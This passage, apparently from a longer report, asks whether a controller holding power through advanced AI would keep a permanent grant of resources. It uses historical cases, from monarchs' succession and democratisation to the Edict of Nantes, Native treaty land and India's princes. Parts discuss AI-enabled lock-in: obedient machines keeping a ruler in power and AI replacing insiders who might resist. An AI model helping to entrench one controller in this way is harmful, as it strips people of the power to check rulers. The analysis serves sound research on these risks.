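The risk could also fall over time. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines a world government that is secure for 10 years and uses that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government has a 10 percent chance of losing power in the first period and the chance halves in each later one, it has about an 81 percent chance of never losing power. If the chance stays at 10 percent per period, the yearly risk still falls because the periods get longer, but the government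 has only a 17 percent chance of lasting through the first 17 periods, or about 1.3 million years. So the risk per period has to fall quickly too. Even then, a secure government helps Ana only if it wants her to keep her galaxies.

### When a ruler dies

When a controller dies, control of the shares passes to someone who may never have promised to respect them. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) describes how the deaths of European monarchs often led to civil war or war between states, and how the instability ended only when a new monarch was established on the throne.

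A ruler has trouble preparing for succession. Without a clear heir, officials can't count on anyone to reward their loyalty after the ruler dies, so they may start backing rivals early. But an heir gains from the ruler's death and may not want to wait. An eldest son is a reasonable compromise, since everybody knows he comes next and he is usually young enough to be patient.

Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, tested this idea on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They compared *primogeniture*, in which the eldest son inherits, with election by the elite and with *agnatic seniority*, in which the ruler's eldest brother inherits. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him or forced him out, or if he died in a civil war. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

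| Succession rule | Monarchs | Percentage deposed | Average reign in years | Depositions per 100 years of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 | 0.7 |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 | 4.0 |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 57% | 9.1 | 6.3 |

To test whether only kings who were already secure could introduce primogeniture, Kokkonen and Sundell compared periods within the same state, using the 12 states that changed their succession rule. With other influences taken into account, the risk of deposition was still 66 percent lower under primogeniture than under election. This makes it less likely that lasting differences between countries explain the result, though a king might still have changed the rule just as his position was improving.

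*Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (2020) covers 28 states over 800 years. It examines successions that followed a monarch's natural death, because civil wars can cause successions by killing kings but rarely cause natural deaths. These successions still made civil war much more likely, and primogeniture reduced the danger. Other succession rules might work as well elsewhere. *Sons and Lovers* (Wang 2018) compares over 1,000 monarchs in China and Europe and disputes the view that European rulers were exceptionally stable.

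Even under primogeniture, a ruler's yearly risk of being deposed was about seven times the 0.1 percent we assumed for Ana. If every deposition ended her share, she would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of keeping it for 1,000 years. But these figures measure the risk to rulers, not to their grants. A usurper who needs friends might confirm every existing grant, and an undisputed heir can revoke one, as Louis XIV did with his grandfather's edict protecting French Protestants. A good succession rule may prevent a contest in which rivals offer Ana's galaxies to their supporters, but it doesn't make the heir respect her share.

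### Rivals inside the regime

A controlling group can also fall out while all its members are alive. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) covers 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Of the 303 whose manner of removal he could determine, regime insiders removed 205, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16. These figures suggest that insiders threaten a dictator more than the public does. They don't show that most dictators fall to insiders, because they leave out leaders who died naturally or left office by constitutional means.

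*The foundations of limited authoritarian government* (Boix and Svolik, 2013) argues that parties, legislatures and councils can help a dictator and his allies share power. Secrecy makes this difficult. If the dictator moves a loyal army unit into the capital, his allies may not know whether he is guarding against a riot or preparing to arrest them, and they may rebel over a harmless order. A council that meets regularly and sees the orders can prevent this mistake, and can also notice if he really is taking more than his share of power.

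But Boix and Svolik think power-sharing works only if the allies could credibly rebel. Meng adds in *Accessing the State* that institutions restrain a leader only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, which strengthens possible challengers. A council that reads every order but commands nobody could therefore warn Ana that the controller was about to seize her galaxies, but it couldn't prevent the seizure.

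Svolik distinguishes dictators whose allies can still threaten them from "established autocrats", who have too much power for their allies to threaten them. Stalin became one after his purges and ruled until he died of a stroke. A lone controller with an army of obedient machines would be an extreme case. Ana would have little reason to fear a palace coup, but nobody inside the regime could make the controller keep its word.

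A group whose members each controlled part of the army would be less secure, but members who wanted the grant to last could defend it. However, like the captains in Myerson's court, they might be willing to fight only for one another.

### A ruler who changes

Even without a rival or a successor, a ruler who lived for a very long time could end the grant through *value drift*, which is change over time in what a person, group or institution aims at. It can happen too slowly for anyone to notice. Suppose a ruler's goodwill towards Ana starts 10 points above the level at which they would seize her galaxies, and each century it moves one point up or down with equal probability. She loses her galaxies the first time it reaches that level, however generous the ruler is at other times. The chance of this happening is about 32 percent within 10,000 years and about 92 percent within a million.

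MacAskill points out that people can already change what they want, though clumsily, by choosing different friends or media, or through meditation or drugs. In future they may be able to edit their beliefs and preferences precisely. A ruler who removed a painful feeling of guilt might no longer mind breaking promises. Some changes could also be hard to undo. In MacAskill's example, a person chooses to want to obey a religious teacher and to want to keep that desire. If a ruler did this and the teacher then opposed the grant, the ruler might never want to reconsider.

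The same technology could keep a ruler generous if the ruler used it early enough to lock in their commitment to the shares. MacAskill also thinks a dictator might later choose to give up power or reflect at length, though he considers reflection less likely without the pressure of open debate.

Sharing control among several people gives less protection against slow drift than one might expect. Suppose each person independently has a 10 percent chance per century of permanently turning against the grant. The table compares one ruler with a group of five who all supported the grant at first.

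| Who can revoke the shares | Chance that they want to after 100 years | Chance that they want to after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 10% | 65% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 77% |
| Five acting unanimously | 0.001% | 12% |

A majority rule works well while most people still support the grant. Once each person is more likely than not to oppose it, a majority is even more likely than a single person to want to revoke it. Requiring all five to agree before revoking it is safer in both cases, but the advantage shrinks if one idea can sway them all, as with the keyholders who guard an AI's instructions.

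### What AI might preserve

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task a person can at least as well and as cheaply, could make institutions last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. AGI systems wouldn't age, and medical progress might stop people from ageing too. However, the paper cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that, without ageing, the average dictator would have stayed in power only about four years longer. It also cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist Russia and China.

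Immortality would matter more if loyal AI systems also replaced the people who might stage a coup, which Finnveden and colleagues think is possible. This would remove the kind of insiders found in Svolik's data, including any who might have defended Ana's share.

Future systems could also preserve instructions much better than people can. A law written today may be hard to apply in 10,000 years, when nobody knows what the people who wrote it would have thought about some new kind of mind. An institution could store a copy of an AI system, or even of a human brain, that understood the law's purpose and could answer questions about new cases. Digital copies also make errors easier to correct. If each copy independently has a 1 percent chance of corrupting a given instruction, a majority of three copies will corrupt it about 0.03 percent of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001 percent.

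Keeping the AI's values the same while it learns is harder. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting the original version for important decisions and telling it only what it needs to know. Several copies could each be given the facts in a different way and then vote, which should remove random drift. Voting wouldn't help if the facts moved every copy in the same direction. A very cautious institution could avoid any reasoning that might change its values, even if this stopped progress in philosophy. But an enforcer that refused to think about new moral questions would be a poor judge of whether new kinds of beings deserved a share.

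Holden Karnofsky had called lock-in a weak point of his argument that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on his blog Cold Takes, he admits that his case for lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing detail, but it mostly argues that very stable institutions are possible and doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to build them. Finnveden and colleagues know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they can't identify and rule out every source of drift. They are also less confident that institutions could stay stable for billions of years than for millions, partly because aliens might interfere.

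MacAskill goes further and thinks some lasting lock-in is fairly likely. He answers the objection that history has always been in flux by comparing history to a roulette wheel, which spins unpredictably but always stops. Past rulers died, misjudged events and lost wars, but he expects technology to remove much of this instability. He adds that if star systems are easy to defend, how people first divide them could matter for as long as anyone lives there.

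Better preservation does not favour Ana's share in particular, because an AI that could preserve the instruction "protect the shares" for a million years could preserve "obey the ruler" just as well. If the controller chose the second instruction, better preservation would only prolong the ruler's power.

### Rules for changing the shares

Fixing the shares for ever would protect Ana from a ruler who changed, but it would also make any mistake in the first division permanent. Suppose a correct division has a value of 1, and there is a 20 percent chance that a mistake in the first division halves that value. If nobody can change the shares, the expected value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

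Suppose the controller can change the shares and will correct any mistake, but has a 0.1 percent chance each year of seizing everything, which would leave a value of 0.1. Over 1,000 years, the chance of a seizure is 63 percent, and the expected value is about 0.43. If the power to change the shares ends after a century, that chance falls to 9.5 percent, and the expected value is about 0.91. A period of correction followed by permanence is then at least slightly better than either alternative. The numbers are invented, and the result depends on people finding the mistake within a century. Most societies took far longer than that to outlaw slavery.

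A deadline for changes can also fail if the controller uses the time before it to strengthen its own position. MacAskill worries that a world that at first commits only to a few minimal moral rules could gradually move towards much more complete lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues see a benefit in moving gradually, since people could reflect for hundreds of years before settling the details. The same timetable allows both outcomes, so it matters who can make changes before the deadline.

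If every change needed the consent of all the recipients, almost nothing would change. If 1,000 recipients each had a 99 percent chance of accepting a sensible correction, the chance that all of them would accept it would be about 0.004 percent. A three-quarters majority would nearly always approve it, but the other quarter would then need some protection.

One solution is to also require the consent of anyone who would lose more than 5 percent of their share. Unlike a veto over any loss, this would allow small corrections. The limit would have to apply to all changes added together, because a majority could otherwise take 5 percent from Ana 14 times and leave her with less than half.

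Delay works best against temporary anger or panic. Suppose the controller has a 10 percent chance of wanting to seize the shares at any given time, and its mood a century later is independent of its mood today. If it has to confirm the decision after a century, the chance that it wants the seizure both times is 1 percent. Delay does little against slow drift, because a ruler who has gradually lost interest in other people will probably feel the same in a hundred years. A century's delay also means that a mortal ruler who proposes a seizure won't live to enjoy it, although a ruler who doesn't age could wait.

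An expiry date on the shares themselves would make correction easy but would put recipients in a weak position, since the controller could take the galaxies back just by not renewing the grant. If the controller had a 90 percent chance of renewing all the shares each century, they would have a 35 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years. Recipients would also have to avoid offending the controller, as they would under a plan to hand out resources in stages.

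The US Constitution combined some of these rules. Most amendments need the approval of three-quarters of the states, but no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. That protection has lasted over two centuries, and Wyoming still has as many senators as California, which has more than 60 times as many people. The Constitution also barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. Because that protection had an expiry date, Congress could ban the trade from 1808 without asking the slaveholding states to give up a permanent right.

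## When have dominant powers given up advantage, and why?

Nobody has yet controlled the world through AI, so evidence about whether a controller would share power must come from rulers who dominated people by older means. In *Democracy by mistake*, the political scientist Daniel Treisman (2020) studied why dictators and narrow elites have given way to freer government since 1800. He started with 316 episodes that met at least one of eight definitions of democratisation, and dropped 46 that didn't coincide with any democratic reform he could identify. (In his online appendix, he mentions Chile in 1909, which one dataset counted only because half of all men could by then read and so vote.) For each of the other 270, he wrote a summary from histories, memoirs, diaries and newspapers, and rated how well the evidence fitted each explanation.

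Treisman calls a ruler's choice a mistake if another feasible choice had a higher expected payoff, even if the ruler reasoned well from bad information. He doesn't count sensible gambles that fail, or decisions to give up power to avoid bloodshed or because the ruler expects to win elections.

On average across the eight definitions, rulers chose democracy deliberately in 23 percent of episodes and could not have prevented it in 3 percent. In the other 74 percent, at least one mistake helped bring it about. Chile's General Pinochet called a referendum he was sure he would win, and lost. Argentina's General Galtieri invaded the Falklands because he thought Britain wouldn't fight. In 1848, Louis-Philippe of France refused to extend the vote from about 0.5 to 0.8 percent of the population, and soon had to flee to England.

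Even the 23 percent figure probably overstates how often rulers shared power freely. Treisman classed an episode as deliberate if reform began before the ruler was overthrown and Treisman found no clear mistake by the ruler. Some of these rulers acted under foreign occupation or international pressure. On the other hand, the 74 percent includes rulers who first made a mistake and later chose reform. Pinochet, for example, spent the years after his defeat negotiating protections for the army.

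In *Democracy by Mistake*, an essay for general readers in Asterisk, Treisman answers colleagues who disliked his conclusion. Some said that irrationality explains too much, since any puzzling act can be called a mistake. He replies that calling an act a mistake requires working out what the rational choice would have been and finding evidence of what the ruler was thinking. Others objected that nobody can observe what would have happened if a ruler had chosen differently. Treisman replies that every causal claim involves such a comparison, and that the best comparisons change as little of history as possible. He also found two or more mistakes in half of all episodes, so he could be wrong about many details and still be right overall.

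A harder problem is that Treisman's list of mistakes includes both too much repression and too little, and both too many concessions and too few, so almost any ruler who fell will have done something on it. Rulers who survived surely made mistakes too, but he studied only countries that democratised, and he makes no general claim about what causes democracy. His data are better evidence that most of these rulers didn't mean to give up power than that they lost it because of their mistakes.

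This weakens the hope that a controller would follow the historical pattern. A superintelligent adviser could have told Pinochet that he would lose the 1988 plebiscite and Galtieri that Britain would fight for the Falklands. A controller whose AI advisers told it only what it wanted to hear might still make such mistakes, but an army of obedient machines could keep it in power anyway.

### Why rulers might concede on purpose

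Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that nineteenth-century elites gave people the vote to prevent revolution. An elite could pay the poor instead, but it might stop paying once the danger had passed. The vote solves this commitment problem because it gives the poor power that lasts after the threat of revolt is gone. Suppose the poor can threaten a revolt only one year in ten, and the elite pays them 10 only in those years. The poor then get an average of 1 a year. With the vote, they could insist on 10 every year.

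Lizzeri and Persico, in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, explain how an elite might gain from extending the vote even when the people without it pose no threat. As in selectorate theory, politicians offer favours to their supporters when they need only a few, and public goods when they need many. Lizzeri and Persico add that the existing voters may prefer the public goods. Suppose politicians hand out favours worth 10 on average to each of 100 voters, when the same money could buy a sewer system worth 15 to each. If no voter can be sure of getting the favours, most may vote to enlarge the electorate so that politicians have to promise sewers.

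Treisman tested both theories and three others. The table gives the average share of episodes that probably or very probably fitted each.

| Why rulers shared power | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| To end a long deadlock between groups | 16% |
| To commit themselves to redistribution and so prevent a revolution | 5% |
| To win new voters for one party against another | 5% |
| To get citizens' help in a war or civil war | 5% |
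| To reduce patronage | 2% |
| At least one of these | 29% |

Mass unrest preceded at least three-quarters of democratisations, but this is weaker support for Acemoglu and Robinson than it seems. In almost half of these cases, the protesters overthrew the ruler and the successors liberalised. In others, people were protesting about something else, such as a lost war or a rigged election. South Africa in 1994 is the clearest case that fits the whole theory. The political scientist Adam Przeworski also cites Lizzeri and Persico's observation that widening the franchise in England doesn't seem to have redistributed much from the elite to the new voters. Lizzeri and Persico's own theory fits even fewer of the cases in Treisman's table, though it is mainly about enlarging an electorate, not ending a dictatorship.

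A third explanation is that rulers concede when they expect to stay in office. Slater and Wong (2013), in *The Strength to Concede*, point out that a ruling party wants to keep ruling, but doesn't necessarily care whether it does so as a dictatorship. It could lose free elections, but it could also win them, so a party with a good economic record and a strong organisation may allow elections it could have refused. Michael Miller, a political scientist quoted in Democracy Paradox's *Democratization Through Strength* (2022), similarly thinks democratisation is most likely when it shifts power as little as possible, which includes cases where leaders are already too weak to have much to lose.

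### Taiwan and Bhutan

Taiwan is Slater and Wong's best example. The Kuomintang had ruled the island under martial law since 1949, and most of its leaders came from mainland China. In 1986 President Chiang Ching-kuo chose not to suppress a new opposition party, although it was illegal. The government lifted martial law the following year, and voters elected a whole new legislature in 1992 and a president in 1996.

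The KMT gave up its monopoly on politics but stayed in power for another 14 years. It won the 1996 presidential election with 54 percent of the vote, and lost the presidency in 2000 only after its supporters split between two candidates. It also kept a business empire that made it one of the richest political parties in the world.

The KMT was under pressure from several directions. Taiwan lost its seat at the United Nations in 1971, and the United States moved its embassy to the People's Republic of China in 1979 (Queen's University timeline). That same year, a crackdown in the city of Kaohsiung helped unite the opposition. Native Taiwanese made up most of the population, and the army and the economy depended on them. Tun-jen Cheng and Stephan Haggard (1990), in *Taiwan in Transition*, called the events of 1986 a "tacit negotiation" between the regime and its opponents. But the party could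 probably have held on to power for years, and its leaders had good reason to expect to win elections.

Treisman's account also explains part of what happened. He lists Chiang's successor, Lee Teng-hui, among leaders whom insiders trusted to preserve a regime but who later undermined it. Party veterans were so angry that they expelled Lee after he left office. Slater and Wong's theory explains Chiang's decisions in 1986 and 1987 better than it explains Lee's later reforms, which went further than many in the party wanted.

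Bhutan is closer to a case of a ruler giving up power freely. King Jigme Singye Wangchuck had nearly absolute power, and according to the political scientist Nitasha Kaul, he handed the daily work of government to a council of ministers in 1998. He had work begin on a constitution in 2001, announced in 2005 that the country would become a democracy, and abdicated in favour of his son in 2006. The government held mock elections in 2007 to show people how to vote. The 2008 constitution requires kings to retire at 65 and allows parliament to begin a process, ending in a referendum, that can remove a king.

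No crowds had demanded democracy in Bhutan in the years before the king introduced it, and many Bhutanese were reluctant to see royal rule end. Turner, Chuki and Tshering find most of the usual explanations of democratisation unconvincing for Bhutan in *Democratization by decree*. The king argued that a small country shouldn't depend on the accident of who inherits the throne. He expected the monarchy to last, and it has. His son is still head of state and supreme commander of the armed forces, and is very popular.

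Some Bhutanese had demanded democracy earlier, though. In 1990, Nepali-speaking Bhutanese in the south protested for political and cultural rights. In the following years, about 100,000 of them, roughly a sixth of the country's population, fled or were forced out, and they had no part in the new democracy. The king was therefore generous to the people who remained after the state had driven out many of those most likely to oppose him. He may also have been prudent, since he depended heavily on India and had watched the monarchy in neighbouring Nepal run into trouble.

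A ruler who expects to die has a reason to limit royal power, because he may trust himself but not every future king. A controller that didn't age, or that could leave its power to an AI that shared its values, would lack this reason. It might still worry that its own values would drift, but people seem to find it easier to imagine a bad successor than to imagine becoming bad rulers themselves.

### The United States after 1945

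At the end of the Second World War, the United States produced nearly half the world's manufactured goods and was the only country with atomic bombs. The political scientist John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that it then chose to restrain itself. It set up institutions such as the International Monetary Fund and the NATO alliance, which gave weaker countries a voice and made American policy more predictable. In return, those countries accepted an order that suited the United States and might outlast the American advantage.

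Suppose a victorious country could take 60 units a year by force for ten years, then only 20 a year for the next 40 as its power declined, for a total of 1,400. If it instead offered the other countries a fairer order that gave it 35 a year for all 50 years, it would get 1,750. It gains from restraint because it expects to decline. If it could take 60 a year throughout, it would get 3,000 and have no selfish reason to accept the fairer order. A single controller with a permanent lead would be in that position.

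Critics doubt that the institutions restrained the United States much. Randall Schweller argued in 2001 that fear of the Soviet Union did more to hold the alliance together. The United States also kept much of its advantage, including a veto in the UN Security Council and, at first, about a third of the votes in the International Monetary Fund. In 1971, without consulting its allies, it stopped exchanging dollars for gold. Still, it quite often let countries it could have bullied say no, and they valued this enough to ask for more American involvement.

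The Marshall Plan is the clearest case of a dominant power giving resources away. Between 1948 and 1952, the United States gave western Europe about $13 billion, mostly as grants, which was about 1 percent of what Americans produced in those years. It asked the recipients to work out together how to divide the money. European governments badly wanted the aid but could not have forced the United States to give it. American officials feared that hunger would bring communists to power in France and Italy, and they wanted customers for American exports. The recipients spent much of the money on American goods.

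The Americans also offered, on conditions, to give up their most important military advantage. Under the plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946, an international authority would own or manage all the world's dangerous atomic facilities. It would inspect every country, and no veto could protect a country that broke the rules. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the system of control was working.

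The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Baruch's order of events would have required it to admit inspectors and stop its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviet order would have required the Americans to disarm before anybody could check whether the Soviets were building a bomb in secret. In December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, and it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

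Historians disagree about whether the offer was sincere and whether Stalin would have accepted any version of it. Either way, the United States was offering to give up a monopoly it expected to lose, perhaps within five years by some scientists' estimates, in return for a promise that no rival would ever have the bomb. A controller whose lead wasn't shrinking would have less reason to make such an offer. But it might find the agreement easier to carry out, since AI could inspect every laboratory at once and remove the dispute over who had to go first.

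### Rulers who no longer need anyone

All three powers depended on other people. The KMT needed Taiwanese conscripts and taxpayers and American weapons. Bhutan's king needed Indian money and protection, as well as subjects willing to obey his son. The United States needed allies with bases near the Soviet Union, and voters who would pay for an army in Europe when most soldiers wanted to go home. A controller with advanced AI might not depend on other people in any of these ways.

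Most of the reasons in Treisman's table would then disappear. Nobody could start a revolution or hold out long enough to create a deadlock, and the controller wouldn't need citizens to fight its wars. A controlling group might still split into factions that competed for outside support, but a lone controller wouldn't have that reason to share power.

The opposite inference is also reasonable, because security removes some reasons for refusing to share. Suppose a ruling party expects to lose 30 from unrest if it forbids free elections. If it holds them, it has a 10 percent chance of losing an office worth 200 to it, an expected loss of 20, so it allows them. If obedient machines reduce the loss from unrest to 5, it does better to forbid them. But if the machines also ensure that it won't lose anything important in an election, even a slight wish to be liked is enough reason to hold one. On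 this view, a secure controller is an extreme case of Slater and Wong's confident party. The view also fits Herd's claim that fear makes rulers cruel.

Experience in Asia only partly supports that view. In *From Development to Democracy* (2022), Slater and Wong treat a regime's strength as necessary but not sufficient for this kind of democratisation. Singapore's ruling party runs a strong state and a rich economy and has won every general election since 1959, but it still has not given its opponents an equal chance. If confidence were enough, it should have been among the first to do so.

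The sum also includes only the risk of losing office and leaves out the value of whatever the ruler hands over. For a controller with linear values, that value would still be the main loss from giving galaxies away, however safe it felt. Under the Marshall Plan, a dominant country gave about 1 percent to people it wanted as allies, which is very different from giving nine-tenths to people it didn't need.

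A confident ruler may also concede less than it seems. Taiwan's KMT allowed elections that it expected to win, and a controller could similarly give away galaxies that it expected to be able to take back. Bhutan's king went further by accepting a constitution under which his heirs could lose the throne. He is the best precedent for a controller that gives other people the power to stop it, but unlike such a controller, he had a powerful neighbor, India, and only one small country to give away.

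## What became of rights and property that dominant powers had granted?

Bhutan's constitution dates from 2008 and Taiwan's first free presidential election from 1996, so both are too recent to show how long such concessions last. Five older cases are more informative. In each, a state promised land, money or self-government to a group it could already dominate or would soon be able to. Four of the promises failed at least in part, though Beijing denies breaking the one it made. The fifth, Finland's promise to the Åland Islands, has held for over a century.

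### France

By 1598, French Catholics and Protestants had fought eight civil wars in 36 years. Henry IV, a Protestant who had converted to Catholicism, ended them with the Edict of Nantes. It gave Protestants freedom of conscience, access to public office, courts with judges of both faiths, and the right to worship in certain places, though not in Paris. A separate document let them keep, for eight years, the fortified places they already held. The Musée protestant's *The Edict of Nantes (1598)* counts 150 of these places, 51 of them with garrisons. *Une solution armée de coexistence* (Souriac, 2009) counts 80 garrisons that the king paid for and nearly 500 other places.

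The king was therefore paying soldiers who might one day fight him. He had resisted this in 1597, arguing that letting one side keep armed towns would suggest that his subjects must stay divided forever. But the Protestants negotiated through a single national assembly, which treated the towns as the guarantee of everything else in the settlement. Catholic towns that had fought the king made 54 separate deals with him and won only local concessions. Henry and his son Louis XIII renewed the Protestants' arrangement four times, the fourth in 1620.

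That year, Louis took an army into Béarn, a mostly Protestant territory in the Pyrenees, and restored Catholic worship there. A Protestant assembly at La Rochelle responded by raising taxes and troops. The Protestants had plenty of fortifications and soldiers, but by the 1620s they could no longer act together. When the king marched through western France in 1621, nearly every Protestant stronghold on his route as far as Montauban surrendered. He offered each town or governor separate terms, and Souriac quotes a Protestant historian's complaint that hardly any governor gave up a town without making a profit. Castres, a Protestant regional capital, joined the revolt reluctantly, and in 1628 a rebel officer had to storm the town to keep it on his side.

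Outside help also failed. England sent more than 80 ships and 10,000 men in 1627 but couldn't save La Rochelle from a siege that lasted over a year and left only about 5,000 inhabitants alive. In 1629 the Peace of Alès took away the Protestants' strongholds and political assemblies but let them continue to worship. From then on, according to Musée protestant's *The last religious wars (1621-1629)*, they could depend only on the king's "good will".

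That goodwill lasted for decades. Musée protestant's *A seeming lull (1630-1660)* attributes the peace to the needs of French foreign policy and to the Protestants' loyalty during the Fronde, a series of revolts against the Crown. Louis XIV then began to weaken the edict. He wrote in memoirs for his son that he would respect what earlier kings had granted but apply it as narrowly as justice and propriety allowed. From 1681, officials lodged soldiers in Protestant homes until the families converted.

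Louis revoked the edict in 1685, claiming that most Protestants had already become Catholics. Van der Linden (2022), in *The Revocation of the Edict of Nantes*, links the timing to the truce Louis had signed with Spain and the Holy Roman Empire in 1684, because forcing Protestants to convert while he was fighting abroad could have started a second war at home. The Edict of Nantes had called itself "perpetual and irrevocable", which, according to Musée protestant's *The Edict of Nantes*, meant only that changing it required a new edict. The 1685 edict, reproduced in English in Hanover Historical Texts Project's *Revocation of the Edict of Nantes* (1995), also calls itself "perpetual and irrevocable".

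About 150,000 of France's 730,000 Protestants fled abroad. An alliance of mostly Protestant states fought Louis for nine years, but the peace of 1697 didn't restore Protestant worship, which remained illegal until 1789. Van der Linden adds that the economic damage to France was smaller than people once thought. Louis could withstand the consequences of the seizure, even though it helped to unite half of Europe against him.

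The Protestants kept their armed towns for 31 years, and their right to worship for another 56 after that. Once the towns were gone, nothing made persecution dangerous for the king, though one could argue that the towns had done more harm than good, since Louis XIII's minister Richelieu saw them as a state within the state. In 1683 some Protestants in Languedoc held services on the ruins of their churches, and a few communities armed themselves. Royal troops killed around 4,000 people, and van der Linden thinks the defiance persuaded Louis XIV that he needed harsher measures, so a group too weak to deter an attack may still provoke one.

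### Treaty land in the United States

In their treaties with the United States, Native nations mostly kept part of what was already theirs, so the treaties weren't grants in the ordinary sense. By the late nineteenth century, though, only the promise of a much stronger state protected their land, which put it in the same position as a granted share.

The promises date from a time when the two sides were less unequal. According to Plains Humanities, a University of Nebraska project, the colonising powers made treaties because they couldn't defeat the tribes. After 1812 the balance of population shifted, and treaties became a way to acquire land, often by fraud or under duress. *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (Spirling, 2014) summarises an analysis of the wording of agreements made between 1784 and 1911, which found that the terms got harsher as the United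 States grew stronger and that changes in the formal procedure made little difference. The biggest of those changes came in 1871, when Congress stopped making treaties with tribes. It agreed to honour about 368 that it had already ratified, according to American Indian magazine's *1871*.

One of these was the Medicine Lodge Treaty of 1867, which gave the Kiowa and Comanche a reservation in what is now Oklahoma. Under the treaty, nobody could take land they held in common unless three-quarters of the adult men living there signed an agreement. In 1892 federal commissioners produced such an agreement, and Congress ratified a version of it in 1900. The Kiowa leader Lone Wolf sued the Secretary of the Interior. The Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock (1901)* describes his two main claims, that the agreement was fraudulent and that the government was taking property without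 fair compensation.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Lone Wolf in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), holding that the three-quarters consent rule couldn't materially limit Congress's authority over tribal land. A rule requiring the recipients' consent therefore protected them only as far as the grantor's own courts were willing to enforce it.

By then Congress had applied a broader policy to much of the country. The Dawes Act of 1887 divided reservations into private plots, usually 160 acres for the head of a family and less for other people. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner couldn't sell it or be taxed on it. It sold the remaining "surplus" land to settlers. Many reformers sincerely thought private property would help Native people by making them more like other Americans, and western settlers wanted the land. *Dawes General Allotment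 Act* reports that the government applied the policy to 118 of 213 reservations between 1887 and 1934.

U.S. Department of the Interior's *Native American ownership governance* puts tribal land at 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934, when the government ended the policy. The loss was 90 million acres, or 65 percent, about 2.2 percent a year. (The National Library of Medicine's *1887* puts the loss slightly lower, at more than 86 million acres.) Some of the lost land was surplus, and some was plots that families lost after the trust period ended and they had to pay the costs of ownership. The Kiowa lost over 90 percent of their land. According to the Supreme Court Historical Society, a federal commission awarded $2 million to the Kiowa, Comanche and Plains Apache in 1955.

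The Dawes Act shows the risk of endowments that each recipient can sell. When a tribe held its land in common, no member could sell part of it alone. Once the act divided the land into private plots, buyers and tax collectors could deal with one family at a time, much as Louis XIII had dealt with one town at a time.

A promise can keep some legal force even after a state has broken it for a century. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled in *McGirt v. Oklahoma* that Congress had never formally abolished the Creek reservation, so a large area of eastern Oklahoma still counted as a reservation for criminal law. But the ruling didn't return the land that private owners had acquired.

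### India's former princes

When British rule ended in 1947, more than 550 princes governed about two-fifths of the subcontinent. India's new leaders wanted the princes within its borders to join peacefully. In return for their states, the leaders promised them annual tax-free payments, called privy purses, and let them keep their titles and personal privileges. The constitution of 1950 guaranteed these terms. The princes had some bargaining power, but not much. When Hyderabad, one of the largest states, held out, the Indian army took it in less than a week.

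By the late 1960s the princes had little left that the government needed, but the law still protected them. In 1970 Indira Gandhi's government tried to abolish the purses by amending the constitution, and fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed in the upper house. The president then withdrew recognition from all the princes by order, but the Supreme Court struck the order down. Gandhi called an election, won more than two-thirds of the seats in the lower house, and by the end of 1971 had the votes she needed for an amendment. The *Constitution (Twenty-sixth Amendment) Act, 1971* (The Gazette of India, 1971) added article 363A, which ended the princes' recognition and payments "notwithstanding anything in this Constitution".

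The government had a good democratic argument for ending the payments. The official statement of reasons, reproduced in *The Constitution (Twenty-sixth Amendment) Act, 1971* (1971), calls privileges unrelated to any current function "incompatible with an egalitarian social order". Taxpayers in a very poor country were supporting people whose only claim was that they or their fathers had once been monarchs. The assembly that promised the payments had not been elected by universal suffrage. Voters had since given a large majority to a government that wanted to end them, and that government followed the constitutional amendment procedure.

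Parliament had widened its own power to amend the constitution only one session earlier. T. Chengalvaroyan insisted in the upper house's debate that members had done so to begin "an era of socialist advance", and not just to assert their supremacy (Rajya Sabha, *Constitution (Twenty-sixth Amendment) Bill, 1971*, 1971).

The princes' defenders replied that the purses were payment for their states, which India was keeping. Ending the purses also saved little, because by then they came to about 48 million rupees a year, less than a tenth of a rupee for each Indian. So a dominant power broke its word for gains that were mostly in principle and popularity.

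The princes lost far less than the Kiowa. They kept much of their private property, could vote, and had access to the same courts as everyone else. Several won elections. Arguably, India was right to end the payments, and a division of galaxies should likewise leave room to end privileges that later generations find indefensible. But a grantor can describe almost any seizure as a reform, as the supporters of the Dawes Act did.

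### Hong Kong

Britain's lease on most of Hong Kong's land was due to expire in 1997, and it had no practical way to keep the rest. In the Joint Declaration of 1984 (text in HKInTexts' *The Sino-British Joint Declaration on the Future of Hong Kong*), China promised the territory independent courts with the power of final judgment and a high degree of autonomy in everything except foreign affairs and defence. According to a summary of the agreement, also in HKInTexts, all its parts are legally binding and these policies would last for 50 years after 1997. But the two governments didn't provide for any court or arbitrator to settle disputes about it.

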